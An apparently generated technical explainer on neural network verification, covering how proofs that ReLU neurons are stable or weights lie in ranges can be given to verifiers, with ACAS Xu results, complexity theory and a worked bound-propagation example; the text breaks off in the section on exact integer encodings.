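# Supplying known facts about ReLU activity and weight ranges to neural network verifiers

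## Neural network verification and the facts a solver can be given

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some region. The programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers, and a search can take anywhere from a second to several days. Most of the difficulty comes from one small component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each ReLU can behave in two ways, so a network with hundreds of them gives the verifier an enormous number of cases to consider. A separate, quicker computation can sometimes prove in advance that a particular ReLU behaves in only one way, and giving the verifier that fact removes a choice from the search. This does not necessarily save time overall, because the separate computation also takes time and many verifiers already do something similar internally.

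### What a ReLU network computes

A ReLU network is a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, $z$. The ReLU then replaces a negative pre-activation with zero and leaves any other value unchanged, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training sets the weights and biases, which normally stay fixed afterwards.

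Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with the one-neuron function $\max(0, 2x + 1)$, whose pre-activation is $2x + 1$. The neuron is active and outputs $2x + 1$ when $x$ is above −0.5, and is inactive and outputs 0 when $x$ is below −0.5. Each half is a straight line, with a kink where they meet. Similarly, if every ReLU in a large network is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network becomes a single affine function of its inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant), which standard methods handle easily.

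Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations, or activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many to check one by one. Many patterns match no input. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations $x$ and $x - 1$, the second can never be active while the first is inactive. But finding out which patterns are impossible also takes computation.

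### Queries, counterexamples and a collision-avoidance system

A verification problem, or query, consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must satisfy. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output violates the property. A verifier proves that no counterexample exists, finds one, or runs out of time.

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype. The system's developers had a lookup table that mapped sensor readings to steering advice, but its size, over 2 gigabytes, raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical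 separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

One of the ten properties concerns an intruder approaching head-on. It covers a box of inputs in which the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (exactly opposite would be about 3.14), the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at least 960. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score in this box. A counterexample would be a point in the box where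 the network's advice is to carry on as before. Katz and colleagues posed the query for 42 of the 45 networks and proved the property for all 42 in a total of 28,156 seconds, roughly eleven minutes per network. For one network and a different property, their solver found a counterexample after about eleven hours, confirming a flaw also found in simulations. Another query, which covered the full range of distances, angles and speeds, timed out.

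Earlier certification work had put the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing can settle a query only by finding a point that breaks the rule. Even a million passing tests leave the query open, because the box contains infinitely many points and a bad one may lie between the samples.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of that gap. One of the seven tools it covers, SobolBox, samples the region at well-spread points, refines the most extreme outputs and declares the property true if it finds no violation. That verdict is "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description. On 100 synthetic queries with answers known in advance, SobolBox got 10 right and incurred 33 penalties. Over the main track it gave 55 wrong or unsupported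 answers, against 7 for all the other tools combined. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth, its count rose to 437. Sampling is still a decent way to find counterexamples, as SobolBox's 317 correct refutations show, but it is unreliable for establishing that none exist.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose some computation has proved that a neuron's pre-activation stays between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for every input in the region. If $l \geq 0$, the neuron is always active. If $u \leq 0$, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, and it poses no choice: it either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero. If $l < 0 < u$, the bounds leave both cases open and the neuron is unstable. (Conventions differ at the boundary. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for instance, requires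 a lower bound strictly above zero for an active neuron. The output is the same either way, since a pre-activation of exactly zero gives zero in both cases.)

In the small function from before, whether the neuron is stable depends on the input region. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the pre-activation $2x + 1$ ranges from 1 to 3, so the neuron is always active. For $x$ between −2 and −1, it ranges from −3 to −1, so the neuron is always inactive. For $x$ between −1 and 1, it ranges from −1 to 3, so the neuron is unstable. Every statement that a neuron is stable therefore has a scope, meaning the set of cases for which someone has proved it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the fact that a neuron unstable on the whole region may be stable on the smaller part a verifier examines midway through its search.

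A neuron can also be classed as "unstable" only because its computed bounds are too loose. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that finding the exact range of a pre-activation is difficult, so verifiers compute an enclosing range and branch whenever it straddles zero. As a result, a verifier may branch on a neuron that never actually switches. A preliminary analysis, run before the main solver starts, is meant to identify these neurons.

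*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that, in the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. For ReLUs, this means $2^U$ subproblems when $U$ of them are unstable, so each neuron shown to be stable halves the maximum. This maximum is a poor guide to running time, however. Proving 200 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network stable would lower it from $2^{300}$ to $2^{100}$, which is still far too many to search. Yet checking the head-on property took only 52,080 case splits across all 42 networks, and the maximum nesting depth averaged 22. Since most of the possible cases never came up, a fact about a neuron on which the solver would never have split may save no work.

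### Three families of verifier

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. For a query, the formula describes the network, the region and the negation of the property, so a solution is a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves the property. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, observe that everything in the network except the activation functions can be written as linear formulas that must all hold at once, which linear programming handles well. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. One part of the solver chooses the cases, another checks whether the resulting arithmetic is consistent, and the solver backtracks when it is not. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, delays these choices. It lets a ReLU's input and output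 disagree temporarily, repairs the mismatch, and splits into cases only after five repairs to the same ReLU. Reluplex solved all of a set of eight simple ACAS Xu queries with a four-hour limit. Among general-purpose SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) means optimising a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. One such variable per neuron is enough, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), and a stable neuron needs none. The solver typically starts with an LP relaxation, an easier linear program that replaces each two-way choice with a convex region containing it. It then branches, fixing variables to 0 or 1 as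 needed. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) treats the number of variables left to branch on as an important indicator of the problem's difficulty. When Katz and colleagues gave their eight queries to the commercial solver Gurobi, it finished three in about a second each without splitting any cases, and timed out on the five that required splitting.

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases, bounds the answer in each and discards the cases that are already safe. MILP solvers use it too, but in this field the name usually refers to tools designed for neural networks. These tools express the property as a margin that must stay positive. For the head-on query, the margin could be the "clear of conflict" score minus the lowest of the other four. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), a lower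 bound above zero proves the property on that part of the region, and a concrete input with a negative margin is a counterexample. If the tool has neither, it splits an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases and computes new bounds for each. The bounds usually come from bound propagation, which carries ranges or linear inequalities through the network layer by layer.

This last family now leads. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that bound-propagation tools have won every recent edition of the competition. At VNN-COMP 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which had a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. The families also overlap. NeuralSAT, one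 of those three tools, runs an SMT-style search and uses bound propagation to check the arithmetic. A leading verifier already computes pre-activation bounds, so an external fact is useful only if it is sharper than what the verifier would have found or takes less computation to get.

### Activity facts and weight-range facts

An activity fact states that a particular neuron is always active, or always inactive, within some scope. If true, it is an implied constraint, meaning that it already follows from the query, so adding it removes no counterexample and affects only how the search proceeds. Fixing one neuron narrows the ranges of later ones, which can fix more neurons in turn. Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds eliminated all the others.

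A weight-range fact gives lower and upper limits for weights, for example that every weight in a layer is between −1 and 1. This adds nothing for an ordinary trained network, because its weights are constants that already appear in the query. If a weight is 0.37, adding that it lies between −1 and 1 rules out no cases.

A range on weights does matter in two situations. In the first, the weights are themselves variables, as when the query is about every network whose weights fall within certain limits. The range is then part of the problem, and leaving it out would change the question. In the second, someone uses the range to derive another fact. Suppose that all the weights into a neuron lie between 0 and 1, that its bias is not negative, and that its inputs come from earlier ReLUs. Those inputs are never negative, so neither is the pre-activation, and the neuron is active on every input.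 The solver benefits from this activity fact, not from the range itself. Anyone who has the exact weights could compute bounds from them directly that are at least as tight as those from the range, so using the range makes sense mainly when it takes less computation or covers many networks at once.

Either way, finding facts takes time. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard, as *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) shows, so practical analyses use bounds that miss some stable neurons. In that paper's experiments, a fast bound-propagation method called CROWN still detected enough stable neurons to shrink the networks considerably, and it added little time. Katz and colleagues also spent time tightening bounds, but they limited it by making a thorough pass only once every few thousand solver steps.

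Finding facts to give a solver is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the facts save, which depends on the query and the solver. A one-minute analysis would have been negligible next to the eleven-hour search of 2017, but it would use more than half of the 116 seconds that the 2025 competition allowed. On one of those ACAS Xu queries, the tool nnenum needed only 1.42 seconds in total.

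## What theory says about safety, savings and difficulty

### Why an implied constraint is safe

A short proof guarantees that adding an implied constraint changes neither the verifier's answer nor the set of counterexamples. Let $Q$ stand for all the constraints of a query: the network's equations, the limits of the input region and the negation of the property. Let $S(Q)$ be the set of inputs that satisfy all of them, which is the set of counterexamples. A constraint $c$ is implied if every member of $S(Q)$ satisfies it, so that $S(Q) \subseteq S(c)$. Adding $c$ keeps only the inputs that satisfy both, and therefore

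$$S(Q \wedge c) = S(Q) \cap S(c) = S(Q).$$

The property holds exactly when this set is empty, so the answer also stays the same. This is true for any number of facts, including facts derived from earlier ones, because adding each one leaves the set unchanged.

If $c$ is not implied, the intersection can be smaller than $S(Q)$. If the intersection is empty but $S(Q)$ is not, the solver will report that it has proved a false property. Any counterexample it finds is still genuine, because that input satisfies every original constraint, so a false fact can make only the verdict "proved" wrong.

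A constraint that removes no counterexamples can still save time, because solvers mostly work with relaxations, which include points that the network cannot produce. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds of −1 and 3, the usual relaxation is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3), where the first coordinate is the pre-activation and the second is the output. At a pre-activation of 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75, though the true output is 0. If an analysis proves that the pre-activation is never negative, the triangle shrinks to the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), which excludes the impossible outputs.

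Another way to use a fact is to rewrite the network. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* deletes the inactive neurons, merges the active ones into a smaller group, and proves that the reduced network gives the same output as the original on every input in the region. The two networks may differ outside the region. For example, replacing $\max(0, 2x + 1)$ with $2x + 1$ is exact for $x$ between 0 and 1, but gives −3 instead of 0 at $x = -2$.

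### The scope of a fact

A fact proved on a region also holds on any region inside it. If $z(x) \geq 0$ for every $x$ in $X$, and $X'$ lies inside $X$, then $z(x) \geq 0$ for every $x$ in $X'$. The fact also holds in every branch of a split query, because splitting only adds assumptions that restrict the inputs. A fact proved only on $X'$ may fail elsewhere in $X$.

Some facts hold only when the negated property is also assumed. For example, the neuron $\max(0, 2x + 1)$ is unstable for $x$ between −1 and 1. If the property is that the output never exceeds 2, any counterexample has an output above 2, so its pre-activation is also above 2 and the neuron is active. A solver can use this fact throughout its search for that query. If the property changes to "the output is always positive", the counterexamples are the inputs from −1 to −0.5, where the output is 0. Keeping the constraint that the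 pre-activation is above 2 would exclude all of them, and the solver would wrongly report that the property holds. Reusing the constraint is safe if every counterexample to the new property is also a counterexample to the old one, as when the limit on the output rises from 2 to 2.5.

Other facts hold only inside one branch. For example, two neurons might have pre-activations $x$ and $x - 1$, with $x$ between −2 and 2. In the branch that assumes the $x - 1$ neuron is active, $x$ is at least 1, so the $x$ neuron is active too. In the opposite branch, $x$ runs from −2 to 1 and the $x$ neuron is unstable, so the solver has to drop the fact that it is active when leaving the first branch. The solver could instead keep the conditional statement "if the $x - 1$ neuron is active, so is the $x$ neuron", which is true on the whole region. Conflict clauses, which some solvers reuse between queries,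 are conditional statements like this one.

| Scope | Inputs for which the fact holds | Where a solver can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | Every input in the region | Any property, any branch and any smaller region |
| One query | Inputs in the region that violate the property | Any branch of that query |
| One branch | Inputs that also meet the branch's assumptions | That branch and any cases split from it |

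Where a fact holds depends on what the analysis assumed. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* accepts only bounding methods that relax the ReLUs and add no other constraints, so that the facts hold over the whole region. This excludes β-CROWN, which also uses the assumptions of the current branch. If a branch assumed that a neuron was inactive, such a method would report it as inactive even if it could be active elsewhere in the region.

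*Clip-and-Verify* deliberately narrows the scope of the analysis. When bound propagation fails to prove a property on a whole box of inputs, it still produces a linear function that lies below the safety margin. The property holds wherever that function is positive, so any counterexample must be in the rest of the box. Restricting the analysis to the rest can narrow the pre-activation bounds and make more neurons stable. When the verifier then splits the box, it can safely keep the restriction for both halves because each lies inside the original box.

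Solvers also benefit from tracking which assumptions a bound depends on. In an example from Katz and colleagues, eight nested splits end in a contradiction, with a lower bound above an upper bound. If the contradiction comes from the fifth split, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth without exploring their alternatives.

### How much fixing a neuron can save

The usual argument for savings is that $U$ unstable neurons produce at most $2^U$ cases, so fixing some of the neurons lowers that maximum. Each case is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Fixing ten neurons divides the maximum by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so going from 40 unstable neurons to 30 lowers it from about 1.1 trillion linear programs to about 1.1 billion.

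Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. The result came from repairing a proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. The original proof relied on guessing a counterexample but didn't show that one with a short enough description exists. Guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive and then solving a linear program closes that gap.

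The flaw in this argument is that a stable neuron stays in the same case for every input in the region, so the patterns removed by fixing it were already empty. Fixing the neuron saves the solver only the work of discovering that those patterns are empty, and the solver may have been able to do that very quickly by rejecting millions of them together.

Usually, no input produces most of the possible activation patterns. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons has, up to a constant factor, no more than $n^{hd}$ linear regions (pieces of the input space on which the network is affine). With two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 neurons, the exact maximum is 45,151, the most pieces that 300 lines can cut a plane into. An ACAS Xu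 network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. That is far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible on/off patterns of its 300 neurons, but still too many to enumerate.

Reluplex came nowhere near either number. Katz and colleagues recorded the deepest nesting of splits in each run, averaged over the networks, and the total number of splits:

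| ACAS Xu property | Networks | Average maximum depth | Total splits | Splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder approaching head-on | 42 | 22 | 52,080 | 1,240 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | 41 | 47 | 1,522,384 | 37,131 |
| Distant intruder, one network | 1 | 50 | 548,496 | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | 1 | 69 | 116,697 | 116,697 |

The depth of a search is not a reliable guide to how much work a fact would save. For the head-on property, even a depth of 22 out of a possible 300 overstates the work. A full tree of that depth has about 4.2 million end points, but 1,240 splits produce only 1,241. The last row has the greatest depth but about a fifth as many splits as the row above it, partly because a search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

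Supplying a fact saves almost no work if the solver would derive it with little computation. Reluplex computes a lower bound on a weighted sum from the lower bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each variable with a negative one. If a neuron's input is $2x + 1$ and $x$ is between 0 and 1, this lower bound is 1, so Reluplex fixes the neuron as active without splitting. Supplying that fact in advance would save only one multiplication and one addition.

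Reducing the number of subproblems can also take more time than it saves. *Clip-and-Verify* compares a lightweight method, which shrinks the input box and updates the neuron bounds from it, with a more thorough one that also optimises the bounds of individual neurons. On the lsnc benchmark, the thorough method left 92% fewer subproblems than the best version of the lightweight one, but took only 14% less time. On ACAS Xu it left 40% fewer and took 12% more time. On nn4sys it left 7% fewer and took 2.4 times as long.

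### Why finding every stable neuron is hard

In the worst case, checking one neuron is as hard as verifying a whole network. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network's single output $f(x)$ is at most a threshold $t$ for every $x$ in a region $X$. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer. This means no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

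Their proof turns a graph with weighted edges into a network that computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

Each edge needs two ReLUs, because $|a| = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a)$. Setting every $x_i$ to 0 or 1 divides the graph's vertices into two groups, and the output is then the total weight of the edges between the groups. Some input gives a positive output exactly when some division has a positive total. When weights can be positive or negative, deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

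*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* gets from here to stability by treating the network's output as the input of one more ReLU. If the new neuron's pre-activation is $f(x) - t$, the neuron is always inactive exactly when $f(x) \leq t$ on all of $X$. One detail needs care, because a neuron also counts as stable if it is always active. An extra input takes care of that:

1. Choose any point $x_0$ in $X$ and compute $f(x_0)$. If it is above $t$, the answer to the verification problem is no.
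2. Otherwise, add an input $s$ that ranges from 0 to 1, and make the new neuron's pre-activation $f(x) - t - s$. At $x = x_0$ and $s = 1$ this is at most −1, so the neuron cannot be always active. It is stable exactly when it is always inactive.
3. For any $x$, the pre-activation is largest at $s = 0$, where it equals $f(x) - t$. So the neuron is always inactive exactly when $f(x) \leq t$ on all of $X$.

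A fast test for stability would therefore give a fast verifier. Conversely, a verifier can test a neuron's stability with two queries, one to check whether the pre-activation is ever positive and the other to check whether it is ever negative.

Exact ranges become hard to compute in the second hidden layer. In the first layer, a neuron's exact range over a box of inputs is easy to compute, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range gives the largest or smallest sum. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases are limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive, so knowing that every weight lies in a narrow range does not guarantee an easy query.

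A complete preliminary analysis can therefore be as hard as the verification it is meant to speed up. For an ACAS Xu network, it could mean running up to 500 queries, two for each of the 250 neurons after the first layer, to help answer one. Many of the 500 would be easier than the original query, because each involves only the part of the network before its neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) describes the exact method, which maximises and minimises each pre-activation, and notes that it does not scale to every neuron of a large network, even if the solver only approximates each optimum.

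Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard, so no fast method can guarantee bounds of a given quality on every network. The stable neurons that practical analyses miss can slow verification but cannot make its answer wrong.

### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

Worst-case proofs leave open the possibility that hard networks depend on finely tuned weights, and that a little random noise would make them easy to verify. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems but becomes fast on average when the numbers are changed slightly at random. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that, under a standard assumption, noise does not make exact ReLU verification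 easy in general.

In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses the network, and every weight and bias $q$ then changes independently to

$$\tilde{q} = \text{clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\text{round}(q + \sigma Z)\big),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number, $\sigma$ sets the noise level, rounding is to a fine grid and clipping keeps the result between −2 and 2. The input box and the output threshold do not change. The theorem rules out any verifier that is always correct and whose average running time, for every starting network, is polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits in its parameters and $1/\sigma$. It assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The result already holds at a noise level of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs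 per hidden neuron and original weights between −1 and 1.

The proof encodes a logical formula of $m$ clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three conditions is true. Four ReLUs represent each clause, and the network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail under every assignment. The maximum output is $m/3$ for the first kind and at most $3m/10$ for the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but at this noise level it stays within the margin with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. The noisy network therefore almost always gives the same answer as the original, so a verifier that was fast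 on noisy networks would solve the logical problem quickly.

The size of the margin is essential. In numerical checks, Soltanalian measured the noise level at which half the trials still had a guaranteed answer. As the networks grew from one block to 128, this level stayed at about 0.0011 when the margin grew with network size, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when the margin was fixed.

Better preliminary analysis would not help with these networks, because even a perfect analysis would find almost no neurons to fix as active or inactive. If the three conditions in a clause concern different variables, the pre-activations of three of its four neurons range from −1/2 to 1/2, and those of the fourth range from −1/3 to 2/3. All four neurons are therefore unstable, and noise of 0.0005 is far too small to change that.

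The theorem concerns networks chosen by an adversary, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. It also covers only noise added before verification starts. If the query covers every network whose weights lie within given ranges, the problem is generally believed to be harder still, as Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Soltanalian also notes that fast algorithms remain possible when the number of unstable neurons is bounded. If an analysis leaves only ten neurons unstable, solving at most 1,024 linear programs settles the query, with or without noise.

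## How ranges for neuron inputs are calculated, with a worked example

Tighter bounds on neurons' pre-activations can let an analysis prove more of the neurons stable. The fastest method produces one number per layer, and the slowest runs an exact search that can take as long as the original query. A network with six ReLUs can show which stable neurons each method identifies and why it misses the others.

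The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 3), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second layer has two more ReLUs, with pre-activations

$$c = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad e = h_3 + h_4 - 2.5.$$

Six ReLUs allow 64 activation patterns, but only four occur. The first two neurons are always active, $c$ always equals 0.5, and $e$ never rises above −0.5, so only $h_3$ and $h_4$ ever switch. A perfect analysis would leave the solver only these four patterns.

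### One number for a whole layer

The crudest method computes a single limit that applies to every neuron in a layer. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, call it the naive bound. If $h_j$ are the values entering the layer, $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_i$ the biases, every pre-activation $z_i$ satisfies

$$|z_i| \;\leq\; \Big(\max_k \sum_j |w_{kj}|\Big) \cdot \max_j |h_j| \;+\; \max_k |b_k|.$$

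The limit on a layer's pre-activations is its largest row sum times its largest input, plus its largest bias. A neuron's row sum is the total of the absolute weights into it. In the example's first layer, the largest row sum is 2, the largest input is 1 and the largest bias is 3, so every pre-activation lies between −5 and 5. The second layer's inputs are therefore at most 5, and its limit is $2 \times 5 + 2.5 = 12.5$.

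This method cannot rule out any of the 64 patterns because its ranges are symmetric about zero, which leaves every neuron unstable unless the limit is zero. The bound is still useful because a MILP encoding needs a finite range for each pre-activation. Badilla and colleagues use it when their optimiser finds nothing better.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic uses each neuron's own weights and keeps track of their signs. If each incoming value $h_j$ lies between $\underline{h}_j$ and $\overline{h}_j$, the pre-activation bounds are

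$$l = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \underline{h}_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j \overline{h}_j, \qquad u = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \overline{h}_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j \underline{h}_j.$$

A negative weight makes the sum smallest when its input is largest, which is why the ends swap. If the weights are themselves ranges, the method compares the products of their end points instead. The ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero, and the resulting range goes into the next layer.

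In the example, the first two pre-activations range from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 4, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always active, which leaves 16 activation patterns. The other two each range from −2 to 2. In the second layer, $c$ ranges from $1 - 4 - 0.5 = -3.5$ to $5 - 0 - 0.5 = 4.5$, and $e$ ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. Both ranges include zero, so both neurons stay unstable.

The low value of $c$ combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 + x_2 = -2$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, and no input satisfies both. Similarly, the high value of $e$ requires $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both to equal 2, which would put $x_1$ at 2, outside its range. Intervals give the range of each value separately, so they lose the fact that several values depend on the same inputs. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of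 Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that the excess width also accumulates, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Carrying expressions through the network

Symbolic propagation keeps a formula for each neuron and delays turning it into numbers. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which an always-active neuron keeps its weighted sum as its formula and an always-inactive neuron gets the formula 0. An unstable neuron gets a new variable that ranges from 0 to its upper bound.

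Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always active, their formulas are $x_1 + x_2 + 3$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 2$. Subtracting gives

$$c = (x_1 + x_2 + 3) - (x_1 + x_2 + 2) - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The inputs cancel, so $c$ is always active, and eight patterns remain. But this version does not help with $e$, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ are unstable. It treats them as unrelated variables between 0 and 2, so $e$ can again reach 1.5.

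DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used bound-propagation methods, keep some of the lost information by placing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. They start from the triangle relaxation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. These three inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this relaxation to Ehlers (2017).

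A propagation method needs a single lower line, so it replaces the first two inequalities with $y \geq \alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets $\alpha$ to 1 when $u$ is larger than $-l$ and to 0 when $u$ is smaller, because that choice encloses less area.

To find an upper bound on a neuron, the method works backwards. It replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, and only then inserts their ranges. For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both $h_3$ and $h_4$, so the upper line is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$. Substituting gives

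$$e \leq \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 - 2.5 = x_1 - 0.5 \leq 0.5.$$

This improves on the interval bound of 1.5 because $x_2$ cancels, but $e$ is still unstable.

Using only one lower line can lose information. Suppose the second layer had another neuron with pre-activation $g = h_3 - 0.5h_1 + 2$. With $z_3 = x_1 + x_2$, this becomes $g = h_3 - 0.5z_3 + 0.5$, which always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With a slope of 0, the method replaces $h_3$ with 0 and gets a lower bound of −0.5 for $g$, at $z_3 = 2$. With a slope of 1, it gets −0.5 again, at $z_3 = -2$. A slope of 0.5 cancels the $z_3$ terms and gives the true minimum, 0.5.

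α-CROWN searches for slopes that tighten the output bound. As described in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, the algorithm starts with interval bounds, does a full round of back-substitution, and adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. It resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. DeepPoly is the special case with no adjustment rounds.

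### Linear programming

A linear program can use all three sides of every triangle at once. For the extra neuron $g$, it combines $h_3 \geq 0$ with $h_3 \geq z_3$ and finds the minimum of 0.5 without searching for slopes. Salman and colleagues showed that DeepPoly, CROWN and several related methods are fast, greedy ways to bound the optimal value of this linear program.

The calculation goes through the layers in order:

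1. Compute the first layer's ranges with interval arithmetic, which is exact there when the inputs form a box.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, write a linear program containing the input ranges and the equations of all the earlier layers. Include a triangle for each unstable earlier neuron and an exact equation for each stable one.
3. Minimise the neuron's pre-activation to get $l$, and maximise it to get $u$.
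4. Use the new bounds to draw the triangles for that layer, and move to the next.

The neurons within one layer do not depend on each other, so Badilla and colleagues solve their problems in parallel.

The maximum for $e$ is still 0.5. The linear program reaches it at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where the pre-activations of $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 1. Their real outputs there are also 1, so $e = -0.5$. But each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, so the relaxed network can reach $e = 0.5$, which the real one cannot. A better linear-programming algorithm would not remove this error, because 0.5 is the exact answer to the relaxed problem.

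Salman and colleagues tested how much this limit matters in experiments that used more than 22 CPU-years. On image classifiers, they compared the largest perturbation that the relaxation could prove harmless with the smallest harmful one that an attack could find. Solving the linear programs exactly improved only slightly on a faster approximate method, and the smallest harmful perturbation found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one proved harmless. The true smallest harmful perturbation lies between the two, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap.

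### Exact ranges with integer variables

The exact method gives each unstable earlier neuron a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\delta, \quad y \leq z - l(1 - \delta).$$

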